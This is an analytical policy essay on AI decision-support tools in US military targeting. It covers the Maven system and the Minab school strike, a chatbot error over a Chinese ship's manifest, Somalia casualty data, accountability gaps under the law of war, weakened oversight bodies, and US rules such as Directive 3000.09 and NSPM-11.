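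None of this is settled, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck, but there was still no final accounting more than 120 days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The head of Central Command has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show what the person could see or how much they relied on Maven.

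A faithful explanation of the recommendation would have cited the site's listing as a Revolutionary Guard base, so it would not have saved the school.

A source trail could have helped if it showed the date of the imagery. The former analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey says staff must revalidate developed targets every three to five years. If so, a seven-year-old image is a good reason to stop. A trail that showed only the date of the last review might have made matters worse, because staff had reviewed the building repeatedly and a recent review date could have made old imagery look current.

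Even a good audit trail would not have shown anyone the analyst's 2019 note, because the recommendation was not based on it. To find the note, someone would have had to search for evidence that the site was no longer military.

### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

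These changes address the right problem. A recheck that includes public sources might find a school's website even when every military database is wrong. It could also make careful review affordable. Suppose 1 per cent of 13,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and the new check flags 80 per cent of those along with 10 per cent of the legitimate targets:

| | Targets | Flagged | Not flagged |
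|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites | 130 | 104 | 26 |
| Military targets | 12,870 | 1,287 | 11,583 |
| Total | 13,000 | 1,391 | 11,609 |

More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Analysts spending 20 minutes on each could still examine them all in about 464 hours. That is about 12 hours a day over the campaign's 38 days, or less than two people's work. Reviewing every target at that pace would take more than 4,300 hours. The danger is that a hurried reviewer may treat the lack of a warning as clearance for the 26 civilian sites that the software did not flag. These rates are invented, and the Pentagon has not published real ones.

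Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst discovers that a building is a school and rejects the strike, someone still has to change the database entry, or the same site may come up again. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide. The same arrangement was in place on 28 February. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

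### The Chinese ship

In the Minab case, the data were wrong before any tool used them, but the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 seems to have begun when a chatbot misread its source. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo.

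Officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding and called off the boarding, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. Nobody has explained what the analyst's superiors checked before the report went to the people planning the operation in the Middle East. The analyst worked for a command responsible for the Pacific, so the planners may have received a finished report with no sign of how much of it came from a chatbot.

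CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. Central Command did not immediately comment. Without the manifest, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented an item or drew a bad conclusion from an ambiguous one. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, a chatbot could correctly observe that uranium enrichment plants use them and still be wrong about this shipment.

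A source trail would probably have been more useful here than in Gaza or Minab, because the analyst had the manifest and a reviewer could have compared each claim in the report with the line cited for it. If the item was not in the manifest, the comparison would have exposed the error at once. If the item was listed but had several uses, the reviewer would have needed a specialist in nuclear equipment or a second source about the buyer. The chatbot's own reasons would have been a weak substitute for a source trail, since a model can generate a persuasive argument for a misreading.

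Officials also had time to check again, because a ship takes days to cross a sea and forces need time to prepare a boarding. Nobody had that time once a missile was on its way to Minab.

Later review caught the false report in this case, but only after aircraft had taken off. One success is weak evidence of how often such review works, because the public seldom hears about false reports that nobody catches.

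### Somalia before and after Maven

The accounts of Gaza, Minab and the ship each cover a single case or a single system. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined whether civilian harm changed across a whole theatre of war after Maven arrived. Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November. The US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. It had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The software detected objects in video and did much less than the Maven Smart System that US forces used in Iran.

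Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the rate per strike follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
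| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The rest of the increase, 19 deaths, came from a higher toll per strike.

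The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than it looks in the table. The shares are about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five), and a difference of this size arises fairly often by chance. The death counts are minimums based on alleged strikes, and they could change as investigators learn more about remote areas.

The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased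 civilian deaths without AI. The earlier period also includes some time under the new designation, so it does not reflect the old rules alone.

A stronger study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same country and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot do this because the military keeps the number of algorithm-assisted strikes secret. The Intercept article therefore calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

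The military may not have the necessary records either. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find them. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication it had been used in the targeting, then wrote that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found no investigation of the technology behind the choice of target in any of them.

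Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and helps the military fight precisely. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This does not show that Maven increased harm or made targeting less accurate, and the data are too limited to rule out a modest benefit.

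More precise strikes can still kill more civilians in total. If a tool reduces civilian deaths per strike by 20 per cent but doubles the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 60 per cent. Maven is meant partly to find more targets and hit them sooner, so judging its effect on civilians requires knowing the number of strikes as well as their precision.

*Maven's dawn* describes one strike in enough detail to show what the Maven software contributed. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Three farm workers were in the vehicle, according to the survivor, who lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

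If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in treating it as hostile. A heat map or a confidence score would have supported the detection, and a source trail would have led to genuine video from a few moments earlier. More time watching the vehicle or a report from someone on the ground might have helped, but a commander in the middle of a raid had little time for either. Maven gave the commander a target that nobody would otherwise have seen, with very little information about who was inside.

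### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The few public figures for Maven's accuracy are old, and they measure how well it detects objects, not whether a strike was lawful or worthwhile. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, the first models, from about 2017, detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny points out that The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia, where the developers had gathered their training video.

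In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven software. Airwars wrote in March 2026 that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain where weather abruptly changes the landscape, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hindered it in Ukraine. Airwars did not say when the desert figure was measured.

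These numbers are not a reliable guide to the version in use at the end of 2026, because computer vision has improved a great deal and Palantir has rebuilt much of the system around it. They also don't separate two kinds of error that a reviewer needs to tell apart. A detector with "30 per cent accuracy" might miss 70 per cent of tanks, which leaves enemy tanks unreported, or 70 per cent of the objects it labels as tanks might be something else, which puts civilian vehicles in yellow boxes. Current figures for each error by terrain would help commanders judge when to distrust a label, but the Pentagon has not published any.

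### Old data, many targets and a second source

Outdated information was decisive in Minab and probably contributed to some of the errors in Gaza, where a phone might have changed hands. It does not explain the cases of the Chinese ship or the vehicle near Barisha. Showing the date of every source would therefore prevent some wrongful strikes but not others.

Speed is a weaker excuse for Minab than it first appears. The site had been on file for years, and the usual final review starts one or two days before a strike. In 48 hours, 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts, seven at a time, could have spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. At the later average of about 340 targets a day, the same review would take around 15 people. An army corps that does the work of 2,000 people with 20 would have about 40 people for this review if it kept one in fifty of the posts it saved.

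A useful second check has to draw on a source that could contradict the recommendation, such as a recent satellite image, a public map, the original manifest or a record of someone's job. The reviewer also has to look for signs that the target is civilian, because a search for confirmation would have found plenty of evidence that the Minab site had once been a base. More reviewers reading the same entry would not have helped. Staff looked at the Minab building several times, and in Gaza the army seems to have tested Lavender against its own intelligence.

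Such sources are not always available. A school with a website is an unusually easy case, and a farmer driving home at night leaves no public record that a reviewer could find in time. An enemy who knows that the software searches the internet could also post a false listing for a school to protect a barracks. A listing found online should therefore delay the strike but not settle whether it goes ahead. For a fixed site that has been on a target list for years, waiting for a new photograph usually does little harm.

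## Who answers when a recommendation is wrong

Suppose the army strikes the yard and the truck turns out to have been a drilling rig. It may be that nobody deserves moral blame, or that a prosecutor couldn't convict anyone. The army may be unable to work out which of its offices caused the mistake, and the legislature may never learn that software was involved. Human review is supposed to close these accountability gaps by making a person answerable for every strike. It works better for some kinds of accountability than others, and in a criminal trial the reviewer's trust in the tool can even serve as a defence.

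### Moral responsibility

According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias first used the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does, but Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine whose behaviour depends on what it has learned. Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon chose to attack people it should have spared. The programmers could not have foreseen the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

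The argument covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately or carelessly. It may also apply to decision-support tools, even though a person makes the final choice. A reviewer who approves a name after 20 seconds has done little more than sign off on it. If blame depends on understanding and control, signing off does not seem to make the reviewer much more blameworthy than Sparrow's commander.

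In an influential 2018 reply, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can keep meaningful control over a system if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An analyst who does not know that the vision model confuses drilling rigs with launchers does not understand the tool well enough to meet the first condition. An engineer who knows about the confusion may never have felt responsible for the deaths, which is the second condition. The officer who put the tool into service after reading the test results could meet both. Tracing responsibility therefore often leads past the reviewer to someone who made a decision months earlier.

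The reply works better as a rule for deployment, under which an army should not use a tool until someone can answer for its wrong recommendations. It doesn't prove that such a person always exists. Human review helps to meet the rule only if the reviewer knows the tool's limits from training and from test results. An explanation of a single output adds much less to that knowledge.

### What a war crime requires

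Criminal liability requires more than moral responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), most crimes require intent and knowledge. To convict someone of attacking civilians, prosecutors must show that the person meant to direct the attack at civilians.

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), Antonio Coco, a lawyer at the University of Essex, applies these rules to an operator who trusts a machine. In one example, a drone identifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle, and the operator approves its request to fire. Because the operator believed the identification, they did not know that the people in the car were civilians and did not intend to attack civilians. Automation bias, which review is supposed to prevent, thus removes an element of the crime.

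One scholar has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected a mistake and avoided checking. Coco notes that no ICC ruling had adopted this reading, and that the operator might still lack intent to attack civilians. The separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack is no easier to prove, because the court's rules require the accused to have actually judged the expected civilian harm excessive. A commander whose screen showed no families beside the yard would not have made that judgement.

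Additional Protocol I sets a lower threshold. It requires an attacker to act "wilfully", which under the ICRC's commentary includes recklessness, or accepting that a result is possible without being certain of it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this broader definition. A commander who noticed that the database entry was dated six years earlier and struck anyway might be reckless, but one who had no reason to doubt the tool would not be.

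Marta Bo has examined this difficulty for AI-supported targeting as well as for autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute (2021) summarises her argument that defining intent to include some risk-taking would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. She concludes that even this broader definition would fail in most cases, because working with the machine changes what the person perceives and therefore what risks they knowingly accept.

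Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies another obstacle to holding reviewers criminally responsible. Their typical failure is an omission, such as not checking a target, but Additional Protocol I and the ICC statute define unlawful attacks as positive acts. Neither treaty makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself, although it breaks the law of armed conflict. Most national legal systems can treat an omission as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to act and was able to, but scholars disagree about whether the ICC can.

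A commander who approves many strikes can be almost certain that at least one will hit the wrong target without knowing which. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes using a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike hits the wrong target is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Under the ICC statute, knowledge includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew a wrong target would be hit. The argument would probably fail, because the crime concerns a particular attack, and for each attack the commander knew only of a 5 per cent risk.

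The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that machines create a special accountability problem. A soldier who fires on a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and Heller thinks a gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than this existing one. He wrote about autonomous weapons, but the point also applies to a reviewer who makes an honest mistake. Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that armies can use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. Bo also says that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system.

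Heller is right that criminal courts should not convict people of honest mistakes just because software was involved. But the number of wrongful strikes that go unpunished also depends on how many strikes an army carries out. Even if a tool makes no more errors per strike than people do, five times as many wrongful strikes may go unpunished if the army strikes five times as often.

At trial, an AI tool's explanation matters mainly as evidence of what the accused knew. A commander will find it harder to claim ignorance if the tool displayed the date of an old source, so officials who fear prosecution have a perverse incentive to prefer tools that show less information. National law can reduce that incentive by punishing carelessness as a lesser offence. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty a crime, so a reviewer who never opened the file could be charged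 even if they intended no harm.

### When the state answers

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. Establishing that responsibility does not require proving what any particular officer knew. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, therefore argues that the conceptual difficulties military AI may cause lie in the law of individual responsibility.

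The state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does so. An inquiry would therefore examine whether the armed forces did everything feasible to verify the target. The state's case is stronger if someone reviewed the recommendation carefully rather than just clicking "approve". An army will also struggle to call its mistake reasonable if its own database contained a warning.

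Responsibility for a mistaken strike is hard to enforce. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal liability or prosecute anyone. Most people who lose relatives in a strike have no government able to bring such a case, and no court where they can sue the attacking state themselves.

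### Many contributors to one mistake

Many people would have contributed to the strike on the yard. One office let the database entry go out of date, and a supplier trained the vision model without pictures of drilling rigs. A designer merged three signals into one line on the screen. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander then approved the result, perhaps after a general had cut the staff who might have questioned it.

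Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan as saying that when civilians die, "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". Staff who prepared the target can believe that the commander pushed them into an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander can blame the intelligence in the file. Bo also cites the scholar Jonathan Kwik, who describes "forced errors", which a person really does make but which earlier failures in the system made inevitable, such as a mistake by an analyst who has 72 seconds and an undated record.

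Adding reviewers can weaken oversight, because each may assume that another has checked. A source trail helps an inquiry more than a heat map does because it shows which office supplied each piece of information, but it cannot show who should have connected two systems. In Minab, the tool that held an analyst's 2019 note had no link to the target database. Whoever was responsible for linking them should answer for the failure to do so, though perhaps nobody had been given that responsibility.

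An armed force can prevent some confusion over responsibility by assigning each part of the process to a named office beforehand. The database owner would answer for outdated entries, the supplier for disclosing known faults, the officer who fielded the tool for its settings, and the commander for the precautions taken before the strike. If the target turns out to be civilian, investigators can check whether each office did its part.

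### Blaming the nearest operator

The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that blame in such systems tends to fall on the person closest to the accident, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Bo quotes her as saying that in aviation, control passed increasingly to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

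Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber in March 2019, a year after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to hold users rather than developers responsible.

Military operators often have as little control as Elish describes. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) finds that automation has turned the crews of air-defence systems from active controllers into supervisors. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. These conditions contributed to the loss of three airliners, including a Ukrainian one that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020. An Iranian court later sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to much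 shorter terms. Victims' families said the trial shielded senior officials.

The best reply to Elish is that the nearest operator sometimes deserves the blame. Investigators found that Uber's safety driver had been looking at a phone. A reviewer has failed at the job if they have an hour, full access to the sources and the power to refuse, but do not open the file. Excusing everyone who works with a complex system would also remove a reason for them to be careful.

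Armed forces often hold nobody responsible when a strike goes wrong. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

Elish describes a real danger, but not a general rule about who gets blamed. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight are a fair test of whether a reviewer should answer for a mistake. A reviewer who lacks the power to stop a strike, the relevant information or the time to use it should not be blamed for approving the strike.

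An explanation can help or harm the reviewer, depending on where it appears. If the screen plainly shows that the database entry is six years old, the analyst can act on that and can fairly be asked why if they don't. If the date is on the fourth page of a technical annex, the analyst with 72 seconds will miss it, but the supplier can later claim to have given a warning.

### Oversight rules and faulty tools

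Many policies allow officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. In his view, the policies do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that they create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the results.

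Wilson and colleagues give examples of this loophole in civilian law. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. The exclusion gave companies a reason to say a system had a human in the loop without saying what the human did.

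Green's critics can point to evidence that some review works. Wilson and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI gained from working together when the AI was not the stronger of the two. The EU units that handle passenger data rejected at least five of every six matches their software produced. Without those reviewers, police might have received the name of every passenger the software matched. And an agency that has to give up human review may keep the tool and act directly on its output.

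Green's own remedy withstands these objections. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, before they adopt it. For the yard, the army would have to plant known errors among the tool's recommendations and measure how many its analysts catch. A rule that only requires an analyst to be present would let the army field the tool even if they caught none of the errors.

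### Secret uses of opaque tools

Citizens cannot hold a government accountable for a strike or a watchlist if they do not know how officials chose the names. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and the least visible to the public, and that AI makes this worse. The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner box is the AI tools, whose workings officials may not understand.

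*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes how AI could hinder oversight. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether an intelligence agency used AI to write an important report, or whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also thinks Congress may have little interest in investigating, because both parties regard AI as vital to competition with China.

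Deeks proposes that the government notify Congress about some uses of AI, much as it already reports covert action. Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, points out that such duties are designed for distinct events, like the start of a covert operation, but a targeting system may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs it wants to hear about, and would need staff who can interpret them.

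Official secrecy probably matters more than the opacity of the model. An inspector who learns that a strike relied on a six-year-old database entry can identify the failure without understanding a neural network. Software can even be easier to examine than an analyst's hunch. If the army has kept the model and its inputs, investigators can remove the entry and run the tool again to see whether the recommendation changes, whereas an analyst can only try to remember what led to the hunch. Patel also cites declassified rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as evidence that the government can reveal more about secret programmes than it usually claims it can.

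### What overseers could see in 2026

Those rulings became harder to obtain in 2026. The surveillance court's orders are classified when issued, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on September 24 that the legal deadline for declassifying an opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. A month later, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the government of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems".

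Members of Congress can see more than the public. They now have some access to the surveillance court's proceedings, though they dispute the Justice Department's limits on it, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). For information about strikes, committees depend largely on the Pentagon, which has not released its inquiry into Minab.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can examine classified information about counter-terrorism programmes, and has used this power to reveal violations under Section 702. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct business. In 2025, President Trump fired two of its Democratic members and the chair also left, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

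A court ordered the two members reinstated, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, kept them off the board while it considered the case. It reasoned that shielding officials from an elected president weakens the public's control over the government. This is a serious argument about accountability, but it fits poorly with a watchdog whose job is to examine agencies the president runs. In November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging judges to protect the board.

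Under these conditions, the board's staff produced the April 2026 report that found high compliance with the rules on choosing surveillance targets. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who said nobody should take the report seriously. The board replied that its staff had followed rules it adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The Volokh Conspiracy praised the report's detailed account of the programme. The report's facts may well be accurate, but the board had no member with different views who could have asked other questions or published a dissent.

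Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, can demand classified documents and interview staff, so they could compare a strike recommendation with the evidence behind it. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds if Congress is told, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) documents a wider erosion of oversight in the executive branch. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and to require those offices to have staff who can evaluate AI.

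### The record an inquiry needs

A watchdog can only examine what an agency has kept, even if it is fully staffed and has every clearance. The US military could not tell Airwars whether computer vision had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A useful record has to preserve the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, because staff may correct the database or update the model the next day.

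Imagine that the strike on the yard kills three drillers and a child in the house next door. The army's record might contain the following:

| What the army keeps | What it shows for the yard | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | Drone image from that morning; a phone located within 300 metres on three nights; a database entry based on an observation six years old | How old and how precise was the evidence? |
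| Model version and settings | Version 4.2; the operations chief had lowered the score needed for a nomination from 0.90 to 0.80 a week earlier | Can investigators rerun the tool, and who chose its settings? |
| Output | "Rocket launcher, 0.87. Strike recommended." | What did the tool propose? |
| Explanation shown | "Three sources agree"; the date of the entry appeared only after a click | What could the reviewers see? |
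| Time spent and documents opened | Analyst: 41 seconds, none. Lawyer: 4 minutes, the casualty estimate. Commander: 72 seconds, none | Did anyone check the sources? |
| Decision and reasons | All three approved; the commander wrote "launcher may leave" | Why did they approve? |

Investigators first rerun version 4.2 without the old database entry, and the recommendation disappears, so the entry was decisive. The drone video also shows the truck with its engine off for two hours before the strike. The commander had time for another check, so the stated reason was weak.

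If the record had covered only the reviewers, the analyst's 41 seconds would have looked like the cause, and the analyst would have become Elish's crumple zone. The settings show that a week earlier the threshold was too high for the yard's score of 0.87 to produce a nomination. The operations chief now has to explain why the threshold was lowered, and the designers have to explain why the screen hid the date. The record should also say how many recommendations the analyst had to review that day and who set that number.

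This evidence would support a claim that the state failed to take feasible precautions, but probably not an ICC conviction, since all three reviewers apparently believed the truck was a launcher. Whether the analyst neglected a duty depends on whether the unit allowed more than 41 seconds.

The record would leave some questions open. It cannot show what the analyst was thinking, or whether they read a document that was open on the screen. It does not show that a clerk in another ministry knew the army had sold the yard. It shows what estimate of harm to the neighbours the lawyer saw, but not whether the expected harm was excessive. And if the tool misses a clinic in another street, there may be no recommendation and so no record of the omission.

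Reviewers who know that the system times them may leave a file open while they do something else, or paste the same reason into every form. Supervisors can make this harder by requiring each reason to cite a particular document. Reviewers may also write less honestly if they expect what they write to be used in a prosecution. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about punishment, and armed forces could do the same for all but the most serious cases.

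An army could still alter an embarrassing record afterwards. To guard against this, it could send an outside inspector a cryptographic hash of each day's records, a short string of characters computed from their contents. The hash reveals nothing secret, but it will no longer match the records if anyone changes them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of approvals instead of reading them all. If they drew 200 from 13,000 and found that reviewers had opened no source in 60 of them, the share among all 13,000 would probably lie between 24 and 37 per cent. Random checks matter even more for surveillance. The freight broker will probably never learn that she scored 94, so she can't complain, and inspectors who review only complaints would miss her case.

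## What laws, military policies and supplier contracts require

Few binding rules require armies to record how long an analyst spent reviewing an AI tool's recommendation, and without that record inspectors cannot check it. Governments' most detailed military rules on AI cover autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed general law on AI, exempts armed forces and intelligence agencies. Policies that do cover decision-support tools tend to let the organisation using the tool set the standard of review.

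### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when forces use them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that under this requirement a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

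The wording is vague because no single amount of judgement suits every situation. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds, while staff planning a strike on a depot may have days. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. This makes it hard to say what would violate it.

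According to Basumallik and colleagues, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence law, the department must send Congress an unclassified notice of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration.

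Most decision-support tools fall outside the directive because they are not weapons. It does cover "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some of these suggest possible targets to their operators. The directive requires the weapons it covers to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. This helps the crew of a missile battery, but not an analyst whose software proposes a target to a commander, who then sends an ordinary aircraft.

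Small differences in a definition can move this boundary. S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Senate in 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. S. 4697, another Senate bill, uses "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a weapon that identifies targets by itself but does not select or engage them would count as autonomous. Both definitions apply to weapon systems, so neither clearly covers a map with yellow boxes on it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap and favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

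### A broader framework and its replacement

From October 2024 until June 2026, a US policy covered AI recommendations for both strikes and surveillance. The Biden administration set it out in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, published alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework banned agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

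Agencies could use AI for other "high-impact" purposes if they assessed the risks, tested the tool, trained its operators and guarded against overreliance. They also had to list these uses every year. The agencies themselves applied the rules, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

The warning requirement was apparently still in force in spring 2026, when an analyst's chatbot misread the manifest of a Chinese ship. Nobody has said whether the resulting report included a warning, or whether it was based solely on the chatbot's output. If the requirement applied, it did not stop the error from reaching the people who planned the boarding.

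President Trump replaced this policy on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The repeal almost certainly includes the framework, although NSPM-11 does not name it, because the Biden administration issued it to carry out the 2024 memorandum.

NSPM-11 applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, including decision-support tools. Tools must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. But the memorandum does not require an explanation for any output or set a minimum standard for reviewing outputs. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little protection where the law already permits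 surveillance, as Section 702 does for foreigners abroad.

The memorandum left the details to later documents, giving officials 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, issue a policy on AI in national security systems, and write a classified annex. That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The civilian rules require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, so the policy could restore much of the 2024 framework or very little, depending on how closely it follows them. The memorandum creates no rights against the government, so nobody can enforce any of these requirements in court.

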